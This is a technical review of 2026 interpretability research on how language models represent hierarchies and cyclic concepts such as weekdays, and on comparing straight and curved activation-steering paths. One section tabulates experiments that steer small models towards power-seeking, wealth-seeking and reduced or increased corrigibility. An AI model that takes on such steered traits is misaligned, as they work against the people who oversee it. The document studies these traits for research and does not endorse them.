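Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied 44 vision and language models in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They represent each concept by the centroid of its members, and report a right angle between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference at every layer. The cosine between these two averaged about 0, compared with about 0.72 between parent and child and about −0.30 between the child-minus-parent differences of two siblings.

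If the members of "mammal" include the dogs, averaging explains two of these three numbers. When a parent is the average of k equally long children with the same cosine between every pair, each child's difference from the parent is perpendicular to the parent, and any two differences have a cosine of −1/(k − 1), however similar the children are. A value of −0.30 corresponds to about four children. The cosine of 0.72 between child and parent does depend on how similar the children are. About four unrelated children would have a cosine of only about 0.48 with their parent, and reaching 0.72 requires a cosine of roughly 0.37 between siblings. If parent classes share no members with their child classes, the derivation doesn't apply and the right angles are a real finding.

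Two other studies avoid the problem by giving the parent its own vector. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) starts from the activations for the parent's name. The main test in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) uses a single word, such as "bird", as the parent.

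### Holding out whole children

If the parent has to be an average, it is fairer to estimate it from some of the children and test it on the others. Park and colleagues held out words rather than children, fitting the animal vector to some words for mammals and testing it on other words for mammals.

Even with held-out children, testing whether the held-out child is closer to the estimated parent than a comparable outsider is more useful than measuring the angle. If we estimate the parent by averaging four perpendicular children, and then subtract it from a fifth, the cosine between the estimated parent and that difference is −0.45. In the ideal hierarchical code, the cosine is −0.20 rather than zero, because the estimated parent still contains a little of each averaged child's refinement.

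For the days of the week, we can average Tuesday to Friday and compare how far Monday and Saturday are from that mean. Both days are next to the averaged range, but only Monday is a workday. In the hierarchical code, Saturday is 1.61 times as far away as Monday. The two distances are equal in the orthogonal code, on the circle and on the graded line. They are also equal for every mixture of Fourier modes, because swapping Monday with Saturday, Tuesday with Friday and Wednesday with Thursday leaves all the distances between days unchanged.

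Weekdays are unevenly spaced on real rings, which could make Saturday look slightly farther away. *Spokes, not a Ring* measured gaps from 44.3° to 59.8°. If the gap between Monday and Tuesday were the smallest and the gap between Friday and Saturday the largest, the ratio on a circle would be about 1.06, still far from 1.61. Whitening the centroids would remove the effect, as it does for other distance comparisons.

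In a larger hierarchy, the researcher can leave out an entire branch, for example by estimating the "animal" vector without any fish. The fish should then be closer to that vector than non-animals that appear in similar texts, such as boats, are.

### Middle layers and longer names

Sakata and colleagues held out entire branches. Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, works on middle layers rather than only the last, and on names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", which Park and colleagues' method cannot handle. They used five hierarchies: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

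For each hierarchy and depth, they approximate the network's computation from a child's activation s to its parent's activation o with a linear map:

o ≈ Ws + b

W is the matrix of derivatives, averaged over the training examples. The researchers then ran the map backwards, which turned the activation for "Japan" into a direction among the activations for places in Japan. They assigned each child to the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's activation. For places, they trained the map on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa.

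In Llama 3.1 8B, this method identified the right parent in 52% of cases for research topics and 93% for organisations, with the other three hierarchies in between. Using the average activation of a parent's children as its direction was right in 29% to 47% of cases. To test whether the model uses these directions, Sakata and colleagues subtracted the original parent's direction and added another parent's at every layer, for example replacing France with Germany in an activation for "Paris". The new parent became more probable than the original in 35% to 67% of cases. These results cover only relations the model already knew and settings that gave high scores.

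Reading and steering results did not always match. On examples that all four tested models knew, reading accuracy for organisms in Qwen3 14B was 80%, but edits succeeded only 12% of the time.

The results count against a per-value code in which every child has an unrelated vector, because a map learned on some branches could not then work on new ones. They don't establish the hierarchical code, because the method doesn't check for right angles, and the map W can rotate and stretch activations freely, so a child's activation need not contain its parent's vector. A curved surface could also explain the results for places, since towns in the same country are near each other, but that explanation is less natural for organisations and professions.

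### Shuffled trees and flat branches

Another way to test a hierarchy is to compare the real tree with shuffled ones, which keep the size of each branch but assign the children at random. Park and colleagues compared siblings such as "mammal" and "bird", which have no words in common, so shared words cannot make their vectors similar. Sibling vectors were similar in the real data and nearly perpendicular after shuffling.

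Shuffled trees are a poor control if the alternative explanation is that the features lie on a curve, because a random shuffle destroys the order along the curve as well as the hierarchy. Suppose the twelve months lie on a perfect ring, with no grouping by season. There are 15,400 ways to divide them into four groups of three, and only three put consecutive months in every group. The real seasons are one of those three, so they would score better than more than 99.9% of the shuffled trees. A better control shifts the boundaries but keeps the order, for example by comparing the real seasons, which group December through February, with groups that start a month later, such as January through March.

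Similarities within a branch can also distinguish a hierarchy from a curve, because the workdays are all equally similar to one another in the hierarchical code but not on the circle. Comparing only the average distances within and across groups would be misleading, because even on the circle, a workday and a weekend day are on average 17% farther apart than two days in the same group.

A model may also combine the two structures. The researcher can fit the 21 squared distances between days with

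squared distance = A + B·(1 if the days are in different groups) + C·sin²(πd/7)

where d is again the number of steps between the days. A measures how far apart all the days are, B the separation between workdays and weekend, and C the ring. The orthogonal code has only A, the circle only C, and the hierarchical code has A and B but not C. With noisy centroids, the split-half distances described earlier prevent the noise from inflating A.

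### Steering siblings and watching the parent

The original argument was about steering, so an obvious test is to steer from one child to another and see whether the parent's logit changes. The table gives the predictions for three steering vectors, assuming that later layers read each day through the dot product with its centroid. Each percentage is the size of a side effect relative to the vector's intended effect, which for the first vector is to raise the workdays relative to the weekend.

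| Code | Add workday mean − weekend mean: Wednesday's gain over Monday | Add Wednesday − Monday: workdays' gain over the weekend | Add Tuesday–Friday mean − Sunday: Monday's gain over Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Circle | 97% | 63% | 0% |
| Graded line | −57% | −175% | 143% |

Steering between siblings does not change the parent in either the hierarchical or the orthogonal code, so it cannot distinguish the two. In the orthogonal code, the parent stays the same because siblings such as Monday and Wednesday count equally towards "workday". Steering with the parent and measuring the effect on the children cannot distinguish the codes either. Park and colleagues applied this test to plants and animals, so their result is evidence against a curve or a line, but not against an orthogonal code with one direction per word.

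The last column distinguishes the two codes because neither Monday nor Saturday was used to compute the vector. Monday can gain only if it shares a component with the other workdays. A graded line would also produce a gain, but the other two columns rule out the line.

As in the additivity test, the researcher should record differences between logits, not probabilities. In edits like those of Sakata and colleagues, recording the level above in the hierarchy would also help. Replacing France with Germany should leave "Europe" unchanged, but replacing France with Japan should change it.

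### Hierarchies from word statistics

Nava and Wyart offer an explanation of hierarchical geometry that doesn't require the model to use a hierarchy. They start from how often two words occur near each other:

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate frequencies. M is zero if the words occur together as often as chance predicts. In the corpus studied, M fell roughly exponentially with the distance between the words in WordNet, by about 71% per step along the tree. Simple word embeddings such as word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate M, so the shape of the tree determines the shape of the embeddings.

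One example tree divides "organism" into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Swapping the two sides of any branching point leaves all the distances in the tree unchanged. Nava and Wyart prove that each principal component therefore either depends only on a word's level in the tree or contrasts the two sides of one branching point. Broad contrasts have more variance than fine ones. With the decay they measured, the contrast between plants and animals has about 1.5 times the variance of the contrast between birds and fish.

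The test used trees of 15 words from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees sampled for each root word. It measured how much the leading components of each tree's real vectors overlapped with the predicted components. The overlap was well above that for shuffled labels in both word2vec embeddings and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors. For Gemma, the result held with and without whitening.

Nava and Wyart also reproduced Park and colleagues' right angles with vectors built only from the fitted co-occurrence pattern. They used the same estimator with separate 70% samples, so averaging probably accounts for part of this agreement. Their model predicts no right angle when each parent is a single word. In that case, all words have vectors of the same length, and the cosine between "bird" and "owl" minus "bird" is −0.60. Whether a hierarchy appears as right angles can therefore depend on whether "bird" is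 represented by the word's own vector or by the average vector for all birds.

The order from broad to fine is a more specific prediction than a right angle, but a curve can produce the same order. If four words lie along a line, the leading contrast separates one half from the other, as it does in a tree. The next two components differ. In a tree, the splits within the two halves have equal variance, so any mixture of them has that variance too. Along a line, the contrast between the ends and the middle has more variance than the one that alternates from word to word. Measuring overlap with the predicted components doesn't test for this difference, so the researcher should also compare the variances.

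For the seven weekdays, the ideal hierarchical code has one component with 44% of the spread, which separates workdays from the weekend, and five with 11% each. The ideal circular code has two components with 50% each. Either pattern could come from the statistics of the training text, since Karkada and colleagues derived rings from the same kind of statistics. Nava and Wyart conclude that hierarchical geometry may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful. Their theory covers simple word embeddings and leaves out words with several meanings, so it does not predict how a transformer represents "Sunday" once the rest of the sentence has changed the word's activation.

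## Comparing straight and curved paths between two values

Replacing a Monday activation with the Thursday centroid should make the model answer "Thursday" under every code, but the codes differ in what lies between the two. If the days lie on a circle, an activation can pass through Tuesday and Wednesday on its way to Thursday. If the days have seven perpendicular directions, the straight line from Monday to Thursday has no component along the Tuesday or Wednesday direction. Interpolation experiments move an activation along a path in small steps and record the model's output at each step. As before, the figures for ideal codes are calculated, not measured.

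### The manifold steering experiment

Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and worked with the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32. Their procedure had three steps:

1. They fitted a closed cubic spline exactly through the seven answer centroids, in a space of 64 principal components.
2. They averaged the model's output probabilities for each answer, with one extra category for all words that aren't weekdays. They took square roots and fitted a second closed curve through these seven points.
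3. For each pair of days, they replaced the activation with 50 successive points along a path, and averaged the resulting outputs over 16 prompts.

The straight path mixes the two centroids directly, while the curved path mixes their coordinates u on the spline s:

straight: h(t) = (1 − t)·μ(start) + t·μ(end)

curved: h(t) = s((1 − t)·u(start) + t·u(end))

As t increased from 0 to 1, the most probable answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day.

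Three measures summarise the results. The distance correlation compares how far apart pairs of points are in activation space with how far apart they are along the output curve. Distances between outputs p and q are Hellinger distances,

d(p, q) = (1/√2)·|√p − √q|

which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

Path energy measures how far the outputs stray from the output curve. At each of the 50 steps, Wurgaft and colleagues found the nearest point q on that curve and added up

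−log Σ √(p·q)

where the sum runs over the days and the extra category. A step contributes zero if its output lies exactly on the curve.

The last measure comes from running the experiment in reverse. Wurgaft and colleagues took 20 points along the output curve and searched for activations that produce those outputs, starting from the straight line between the centroids. They then measured how closely the resulting path follows the activation curve:

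R² = 1 − (squared distances from the path to the curve) / (squared distances from the path to its own mean)

They ran the same tests on months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

| Measure | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Distance correlation, straight | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Path energy, curved | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
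| Path energy, straight | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| R² of the optimised path | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| R² of the straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The curved path does better on every measure. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that activations and outputs share one geometry, and that steering requires finding the right geometry instead of the right direction. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary for general readers, calls the match striking because the two geometries need not align.

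### The same results from seven perpendicular directions

Most of this pattern would also appear if the weekdays had no circular arrangement. In the orthogonal code, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is half Monday and half Thursday, so the output jumps from one to the other. The spline passes through the centroids of Tuesday and Wednesday because the researcher fitted it through them, so the model would name all four days in order. Between Monday and Tuesday, the spline is close to an equal mix of the two, with a coefficient of 0.60 for each at the midpoint.

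Path energy is lower for the curved path for the same reason. An output split evenly between Monday and Thursday has an energy of about 0.35 because no point on the output curve has that mixture, while an output split between Monday and Tuesday has almost no energy.

The correlation between distances along the two curves is also high by construction. Days with perpendicular representations are evenly spaced along both splines, so each distance is the number of steps times a constant, and the correlation is 1. It would still be 1 if the researcher fitted both splines in the order Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday and so on. With ages, the longest distances are sums of 90 steps, so irregular spacing largely averages out, and a correlation of 0.999 is weak evidence about the shape.

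In the reverse experiment, the target outputs pass through Tuesday and Wednesday, so the search has to find activations that produce those days. The natural centroids are one solution, however the model encodes the days. The search had 32 dimensions and could have found others, so the R² of 0.77 is some evidence that natural activations are an easy way to produce these outputs, but not that they form a circle.

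The study's video experiment has a more direct problem because its activation and output curves come from the same vectors. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict frames of a game in which a car climbs a hill. They computed the "output" probabilities for the car's position from the distances between the activation and the position centroids. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The predicted frames are better evidence. On the straight path the car appeared blurred or in an ambiguous place, while on the curve it moved smoothly uphill.

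### What the straight-line figures reveal

Straight distances between centroids are more informative because the fitting procedure does not make them grow with calendar distance. In an orthogonal code, all 21 pairwise distances are equal.

The published correlation of 0.89 does not test this cleanly, because 84 of the 91 points are interpolated. Wurgaft and colleagues added four points from the spline for every pair of days, and points that are close together along a smooth curve are also close in a straight line, whatever code produced the centroids. With evenly spaced days and all pairs included, the correlation would be 0.98 on a perfect circle and about 0.7 in an orthogonal code, and the measured value lies between the two. For months, it would be 0.98 on a circle and between 0.4 and 0.5 in an orthogonal code, so the measured 0.53 is much closer to the orthogonal code.

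These estimates are rough because Wurgaft and colleagues left out pairs of points on the same path between two centroids, and because the months are not perfectly spaced (even their distances along the curve correlate at only 0.89). But the straight line's R² supports the same conclusion. Averaged over all pairs of days, it would be 0.59 on a perfect circle and about 0.3 in an orthogonal code. The measured value, 0.42, is again between the two, as one would expect if the days were stored as a mixture of Fourier modes.

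A simpler check uses only the centroids. *Spokes, not a Ring* computed the shortest closed tour through the seven weekday centroids and recovered the calendar order for every ring it fitted. In an exactly orthogonal code, all 360 tours have the same length, so noise would produce the calendar order with probability 1/360. The result is evidence against seven unrelated directions, but it does not distinguish a circle from a mixture of modes, which would pass the check just as easily.

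### Chords and arcs

If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the straight path between two days is a chord and the curved path is an arc. For days d steps apart, the chord's midpoint is cos(πd/7) from the centre. The chord passes through the same angles as the arc, so a model whose output depends only on the angle would output the same days in the same order along both paths.

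The table compares the two paths. The last two columns give the probability of unrelated words halfway along the straight path. For these columns, we assume that a day's logit is 10 times the activation's component along that day's centroid, and that all unrelated words together count as much as one token with a logit of 5.

| Days apart | Distance from centre at midpoint | Length of arc relative to chord | Share of chord nearest to a day in between | Unrelated words, circle | Unrelated words, orthogonal |
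|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.03 | none | 2% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.15 | 38% | 20% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 1.38 | 29% | 89% | 33% |

The average path energies include pairs of neighbouring days, which are almost useless for comparing the paths but make up a third of all pairs of weekdays. Reporting the energies separately for pairs one, two and three days apart would be more informative.

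On the chord from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday and Wednesday should each rank first for about seven of the 50 steps, compared with about 17 on the arc. A plot might make the short stretches on the chord look like a jump, so the researcher should check the ranking at every step before concluding that the model skipped a day.

If the model does skip Tuesday and Wednesday, its output doesn't depend only on the angle around a perfect circle. One possible reason is that later layers also respond to the distance from the centre, which falls to 0.22 on this path. This could also explain the unrelated words, because when the component for every day shrinks, words outside the week can outscore the days more easily. With a circle, unrelated words should then become much more common as the days get farther apart, whereas with the orthogonal code their share should be the same for every pair. The published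 averages don't distinguish the circle from the orthogonal code, but the recorded outputs could.

The other possible reason is that the code extends beyond the plane of the circle. Suppose later layers compare an activation with the full centroids, and the second and third Fourier modes have equal power. Between days two steps apart, the straight path then passes through the day in between only if the first mode has more than 81% of the power. For days three steps apart, the first mode needs more than 86%. Word statistics of the kind described earlier would give it at most two thirds, so the straight path should jump.

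Wurgaft and colleagues found at least one dimension besides position around the circle. They grouped weekday questions in Llama 3.1 70B by how many days the model had to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Each group formed its own circle, and the circles together formed a shape like a curved cylinder. Steering around each of the first three circles kept the days in order, but the answers became less certain from one group to the next, so position around the circle doesn't determine the output by itself.

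### Making the two paths comparable

The two interventions also replaced different amounts of the activation. Wurgaft and colleagues overwrote the whole vector with a mixture of centroids on the straight path, but on the curve they changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Some of the unnatural outputs on the straight path could come from erasing information about the prompt.

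A fair straight path would stay within the same 64 components. Until someone tests one, comparing the outputs at the ends of the existing paths offers a partial check. Both methods are supposed to reach the same centroid there, so any difference in output must come from how much each method replaced.

### Restoring the distance from the centre

A norm-matched straight path separates the effect of the radius from that of other dimensions. Let ℓ(t) be a point on the straight path and m the mean of the seven centroids. The control uses

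h(t) = m + ρ(t)·(ℓ(t) − m)/|ℓ(t) − m|

where ρ(t) changes evenly from the starting day's distance from m to the final day's. On a perfect circle, this turns the chord into the arc, although the activation moves fastest in the middle. If Tuesday and Wednesday now appear, the shorter radius caused the jump. If the model still jumps, the code uses other dimensions. In the orthogonal code the rescaled midpoint is still an equal mix of Monday and Thursday, only stronger.

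The rescaling should be around the centre of the ring, not around zero. Suppose a ring of radius 1 has its centre at distance 2 from zero, in a direction perpendicular to the ring's plane. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, restoring the activation's total length raises its distance from the centre, measured in the ring's plane, only from 0.22 to 0.25. The control would appear to fail even though it had hardly changed the radius.

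### Changing the order and leaving out a day

A spline that visits the centroids in shuffled order tests how much of the result comes from visiting them. Suppose the order is Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday. The outputs will hit those days in that order under every code, so only the outputs between them are informative. On the way from Monday to Thursday, a circular code should produce Tuesday and Wednesday even though the spline doesn't visit their centroids there, while an orthogonal code should produce only Monday and Thursday.

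The researcher should refit the output curve in the same shuffled order and recalculate the path energy. The energy rises if the values lie on a circle, but stays the same in an orthogonal code, where no order is special. Repeating this for all 360 orders would show how the calendar order's energy ranks among them.

The most direct test of whether the curve predicts anything is to leave out a value. The researcher excludes Tuesday from both the spline fit and the data used to compute the principal components, then steers from Monday to Wednesday. If the days lie on a perfect circle, the new spline passes Tuesday's angle at a distance of 0.95 from the centre, so the model should answer "Tuesday". In the orthogonal code, the same point has coefficients of 0.74 each for Monday and Wednesday and zero for Tuesday. With a mixture of modes, Tuesday ranks first only if the first mode has more than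 80% of the power.

This test doesn't need steering. When the days lie on a circle and the curve is refitted without Tuesday, Tuesday's centroid is 0.05 from the curve's prediction and 0.38 from the midpoint of the straight line between its neighbours. In the orthogonal code, the curve predicts worse than the line, with a distance of 1.52 compared with 1.22. Centroids for ages are close together, so a straight line between neighbouring ages would predict a single missing age almost as well as the curve. The researcher should therefore leave out a whole block of years.

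The next table lists, in order, the days that should rank first along each path. All paths run from Monday to Thursday except the last, which runs from Monday to Wednesday.

| Path | Orthogonal or hierarchical | Circle | Graded line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Monday, Thursday | All four days, weak in the middle | All four days |
| Straight, with distance from the centre restored | Monday, Thursday | All four days | All four days |
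| Spline in calendar order | All four days | All four days | All four days |
| Shuffled spline, direct from Monday to Thursday | Monday, Thursday | All four days, weak in the middle | All four days |
| Spline fitted without Tuesday | Monday, Wednesday | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday |

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the spline in calendar order, the only path with the same prediction in every column. They report none of the three controls, although in the reverse experiment they penalised activations along the path whose length differed from that of the endpoints. They did this for every task except weekdays, to stop the search from finding a shortcut through very long activations. *Spokes, not a Ring* matched the size of a random edit to that of a movement along the ring, but only to test the time of day, and it did not correct the radius of a straight path. It also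 found that the smooth transitions depend on steering close to the output, since steering at layer 2 changed the answers in steps.

### Learning the path from the outputs

One objection to the spline is that researchers must supply labelled centroids, an order for them and a decision about whether the curve closes (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026, *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*). For weekdays and months, Wurgaft and colleagues took the order from the centroids' angles in the first two principal components, but they still decided themselves that the curve should close.

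Oozeer and colleagues treat every steering path as the shortest route under some rule for measuring distance. With ordinary distances, this route is a straight line. They trained an encoder network to map activations to new coordinates, where distances match differences between the model's outputs. The shortest path then avoids activations that produce unusual outputs. Finding it doesn't require a label for each prompt or an order for the days.

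This test used the same four tasks, model and layer. On every task, the learned path gave the target 1.4 to 5.7 times the probability that the better of the straight line and the spline did. Its path energy was 12 times lower for weekdays and 2.4 times lower for months, but higher than the alternatives' for letters and ages.

The weekday result shows that finding a good path doesn't require supplying the order of the days. However, the training used distances between outputs, and path energy also measures outputs, so a low energy doesn't establish how the activations store the days. Oozeer and colleagues describe their data as finite and clustered, and claim only that a smooth approximation is useful for steering.

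### Curved steering for traits and behaviours

Most concepts that people want to steer, such as rudeness or power-seeking, have no agreed sequence of values to pass through. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) tested curved paths for eight such concepts in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. The method uses kernel principal component analysis, which adds products of an activation's coordinates before finding the main directions. A straight step in this expanded space becomes a curved one when the method maps it back to the original space. It also restores the part of the activation that the main directions don't capture.

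The first four rows below give the increase in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behaviour. The other four give the increase in a language model judge's score out of 100.

| Concept | Llama, curved | Llama, straight | Phi, curved | Phi, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
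| Corrigibility | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

Curved steering did better in ten of the 16 comparisons, straight steering did better in five, and one was a tie. Four of the five comparisons where straight steering did better were in Llama, where it did much better on rudeness and humour. The better method for a concept can differ between models, as it does for corrigibility and rudeness, so results from one model are not enough to conclude that a concept is curved or straight.

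Raval and colleagues suggest predicting which method will work by checking whether the curved method takes longer steps for examples that lie farther from their counterparts with the opposite trait. The rank correlation between step length and distance was between 0.38 and 0.54 for self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, all traits on which the curved method clearly did better in Llama. It was −0.42 for corrigibility and close to zero for the other traits.

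They also found that the best steering direction differed between groups of corrigibility examples. A curved method can adapt to these differences, but so could a separate straight direction for each group. Better results from curved steering are therefore evidence against a single direction for the whole concept, but they don't show whether the examples lie on a curve or in clusters.

### When curvature should matter

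If curvature causes the advantage, the two methods should give similar results on flat data and different results on curved data. Raval and colleagues tested this on artificial data from two patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. With a curvature setting below 2, the methods performed similarly. Above about 8, straight steering pushed points far from the data, while curved steering remained stable.

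This design changes the size of the data along with its curvature. The sphere's radius is 10 divided by the curvature setting, so it shrinks from 100 to 0.5, while the steering strengths go up to 20 at every setting. At the highest curvature, the longest straight step is 40 times the radius. The curved method's strength is measured in a different space, so equal strengths don't necessarily produce equal displacements. A better test would set the step as a fraction of the distance between the two classes and match the final displacement across methods.

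*PersonaManifold* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models. It compares straight and curved paths between personas, the characters a model can adopt. The two paths nearly coincide when there is little curvature between the personas. When the curvature is strong, the straight path crosses regions that contain no observed persona, and the outputs there become incoherent. The paper uses the ratio of the curved path's length to the straight path's length to predict when the curved path will help.

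The ratio of the curved path's length to the straight path's length is useful for choosing a steering method, but it doesn't show whether a network encodes the days of the week on a circle or as seven orthogonal directions. Between Monday and Thursday, the ratio is 1.38 on a perfect circle. With orthogonal directions, a path through Tuesday and Wednesday is three times as long as the direct one even if it is made of straight segments, so the days would look more "curved" than they do on a circle.

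Straight segments are also a useful control for the weekday spline, because they pass through the same centroids in the same order without assuming a smooth curve. On a circle of radius 1, these segments never come closer to the centre than 0.90, so they should work almost as well as the spline. If they do, the spline's advantage over the direct path comes from passing through the intermediate centroids, not from its smoothness.

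### Length and direction

Any comparison of straight and curved steering can confuse an activation's direction with its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separated the two in seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Linear probes worked almost equally well on full activations and on activations rescaled to length 1, while probes that received only the length performed near chance, so the information about these concepts is in the direction.

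They then steered activations to a chosen cosine γ with the concept direction, in two ways. One added the steering vector with a strength calculated separately for each token. The other rotated the activation to the same final direction without changing its length. If the activation starts perpendicular to the concept, addition increases its length by a factor of

1/√(1 − γ²)

which is 1.40 for γ = 0.7. The two methods therefore differ only in length.

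At high strength, rotation damaged the model's general abilities more than addition did. It raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by a larger amount and often reduced accuracy on a general-knowledge test. Aparin and Gaintseva confirmed the role of length by rescaling the activation while keeping its direction fixed. At γ = 0.7, making the activation 20% longer lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the intended concept changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

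Keeping the original length was not enough to make steering safe, either. Two methods that preserved it had different side effects because they changed the direction by different amounts at different tokens. A norm-matched control should therefore also match the amount of directional change at each token, not just on average.

These results make it plausible that activation length affects unrelated words in the weekday case too, but the geometry is different. Aparin and Gaintseva measured length from zero, and their additions made activations longer. The straight path between two weekday centroids moves closer to the centre of the ring, which may barely change the total length. A comparison of weekday paths should record, at every step, the angle around the ring, the distance from its centre and the total length of the activation.

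## Testing whether the points between known values mean anything

A spline through the seven weekday centroids includes points between them, and a researcher can set an activation to any of these. No prompt produced these points, so they may have no meaning in the model. If they do have one, such as "late on Monday", the ring is a continuous coordinate; otherwise, the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. As before, the figures for ideal codes are calculated, not measured in a model.

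### Two conditions for a continuous code

A circle of centroids is weak evidence of continuity. Karkada and colleagues derived such circles from word statistics that fix the positions of the seven words but do not define the arcs between them.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) counts a code as continuous only if natural inputs produce activations at the intermediate points and those activations affect the model as an intermediate value would.

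Either condition can hold without the other. The topic of a text can push a Monday activation towards Tuesday, so activations can occupy the points between the two days without those points having a meaning. An activation halfway between two days can also make the model split its answer evenly between them, even if no text produces such an activation.

The researcher also has to specify the intermediate value. For ages 40 and 50, it could be 45. No day of the week falls between Monday and Tuesday, so Gupta and colleagues tested two candidates for what lies between them, the time of day and uncertainty about which day it is.

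### Steps at layer 2, smooth change at layer 28

Most of their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B. They put each weekday into 20 neutral sentences, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and fitted a closed spline s(u) through the centroids at the weekday token. To steer a sentence about day k, they used

h′ = h + s(u) − μ(k)

which moves the day along the spline and keeps everything else about the sentence. They then measured the effect at the full stop.

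When they moved around the ring at constant speed at layer 2, the output changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays, so the total change rose in seven steps. At layer 28 the change was much smoother. This qualifies Wurgaft and colleagues' finding of smooth transitions, because they also steered at layer 28, where only a few layers remain to sharpen the differences.

Abrupt steps in the output are weak evidence of a discrete code, because the softmax can create them from a continuous one. Suppose the days of the week lie on a perfect circle, each day's logit is 10 times the activation's component along that day's centroid, and no other words compete. The output distribution then changes 2.6 times as fast halfway between two days as at a day.

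The design reduces this problem in two ways. First, the seven weekday names together receive only 2.1% of the next-token probability in the neutral sentences, compared with 73.9% in weekday sums. Second, the researchers also measured changes in the residual stream, before the softmax. With steering fixed at layer 2, the contrast between the days and the arcs grew from layer 3 to layer 31.

They found the same steps in weekday sums, but there they steered different tokens at early and late layers. Steering the weekday token produced the right answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never by layer 22. Steering the answer token failed until layer 18 and reached 83% by layer 31. Because the early experiment changes the starting day and the late one changes the answer, layer depth may not be the only cause of the difference.

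### Sensitivity and activation plateaus

The steps resemble a more general pattern. In *Interim research report* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel reported that small changes to a natural activation in GPT-2 hardly affect later layers. They called these flat areas activation plateaus and suggested that the network may be correcting small errors.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved activations in straight lines between pairs of prompts that differed only in their last word. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" as its last word, the output stayed flat, jumped and stayed flat again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost evenly. The jumps became sharper with training and model size, and were nearly absent in untrained models. Jumps can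 therefore appear between many pairs of words, so an experiment on weekdays needs other word pairs for comparison.

*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) examined the effect in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became flatter, and the boundaries between them sharper, as more layers separated the intervention from the measurement, so steering at layer 2 should produce sharper steps than steering at layer 28. Holding constant the output of the MLPs (the part of each layer that processes each token position separately) removed the plateaus, while doing the same to attention had little effect.

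Gupta and colleagues measured sensitivity with the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the layer-28 activation with respect to the layer-2 activation. The overall size of J is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The sensitivity to a small change in one direction t is |Jt|. They evaluated J at 56 positions around the ring and 17 distances from its centre.

The overall sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday, which extended outwards like spokes. The table shows how many times more sensitive the model was between weekdays than at them.

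| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the centroids' subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The first row is strong evidence that later layers of Llama and Mistral pull activations towards the nearest day, but weaker evidence that the points between days are unnatural. If natural activations lie on plateaus, they should be stable in most directions. But in other directions, the contrast is modest in Llama and absent in GPT-2 XL.

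Some evidence links stability to natural activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that activations built from a sparse autoencoder's latents lacked the plateaus that surround natural ones. But Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established what causes plateaus or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations.

They also checked whether the seven minima appear only because the output includes tokens for seven weekdays. Removing the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output weakened the pattern considerably, but seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 tokens showed the same peaks. The weekday logits therefore explain only part of the pattern.

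### Time of day

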